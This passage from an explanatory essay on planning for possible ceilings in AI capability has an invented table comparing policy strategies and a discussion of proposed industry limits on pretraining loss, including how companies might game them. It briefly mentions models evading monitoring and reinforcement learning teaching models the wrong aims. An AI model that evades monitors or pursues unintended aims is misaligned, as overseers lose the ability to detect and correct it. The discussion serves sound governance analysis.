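A planner can also compare whole strategies under different outcomes. The figures in this invented example are total losses, including the cost of preparation, so lower is better.

| Strategy | AI stops below human level | AI stops near human level | AI goes well above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that AI will stop | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Cheap measures now, with triggers for more | 1 | 3 | 30 |
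| Severe restrictions now | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The next table gives the average loss for four different forecasts.

| Chance of below, near and above | Assume that AI will stop | Cheap measures and triggers | Severe restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 42%, 16%, 42% | 22.6 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 41 | 24.4 | 20 |

Cheap measures with triggers do best for the two middle forecasts, which differ greatly. A planner who is 98 percent sure that AI will stop below human level should do nothing, and one who is 80 percent sure that it will go well above should restrict it now. Other numbers would move these boundaries. For example, if the restrictions were likely to fail, their loss in the last column would be much higher than 20, and the case for them would weaken or disappear.

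Planning for a plateau is also different from planning for no change. Genewein and colleagues describe "Cognitive Industrialization", in which today's AI becomes so cheap and widely available that businesses buy mental work as a standard commodity. They think some version of this is highly plausible even if their cost estimates are off by some orders of magnitude, or if current trends last only another five years. It wouldn't require AI to become any more capable than it is now. Workers may need retraining and tax systems may need changing even if AI never passes human level, so a government can start on both without settling the argument about ceilings. (Genewein and colleagues caution that much useful work may need larger models, which would keep costs up.)

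Some measures have to be taken early, whether or not the triggers have been met. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power once AI reaches the level of skilled human experts. People may accept such an agreement while nobody knows who will build the leading system, but a country or company with a clear lead has much less reason to sign. They also suggest developing AI tools for government decisions and removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using good ones. Neither takes much money or effort, and both would help even if AI stayed about as capable as it is today.

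### Ceilings that people impose

People can try to impose a ceiling as well as forecast one. Unlike a forecast, which can only be right or wrong, an imposed limit can fail because people evade it, abandon it or apply it to the wrong quantity.

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI's behaviour (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The first milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, another name for this loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). With natural logarithms, a model at that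 level gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about one-half on average (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50).

Like the triggers described above, the limit has a measurement and a condition for going further. But companies would first have to agree on the units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 130, their losses per piece are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks closer to the limit although it is no better. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would solve this.

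It is harder to stop companies from gaming the limit. They would want a strong model's measured loss to look worse than it really is, so that the model appears to be within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, and because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, its loss would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one, or struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to game the limit.

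Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, so Kaplan considers it a poor basis for a limit by itself, though he welcomes the idea of shared measures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example from his reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

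Such a limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they have made this shift before, without any agreement forcing them to. Kaplan thinks a second shift could make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning carries a higher risk of teaching a model the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the GPT-4.5 example is valid regardless. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

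Larsen and colleagues raise the possibility that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Those AI researchers could then probably build still more capable systems despite the imposed limit on pretraining. In that case, AI would pass human level even though the limit held.

Progress can also build up while a limit is in force. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year during a two-year limit, companies will have a ninefold gain available when it ends. They could use much of it at once, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could use it sooner. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Because it would shorten the warning time that the limit was supposed to provide, they would also restrict research on better pretraining methods, which seems much harder to police than the size of a training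 run.

They still support the proposal. A delay is useful if people use it to improve monitoring, and the overhang makes things worse overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, and once they had a shared standard, they could extend it to other kinds of training. These are good reasons to try a limit, as long as plans don't treat its success as certain.

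A planner can account for an imposed limit by lowering p in the decision rule. If a limit has a 30 percent chance of keeping AI from going far above human level when hardware would allow it, p falls from 21 percent to about 15 percent. In the earlier example, that is still high enough to justify cheap and effective precautions, with or without side effects.
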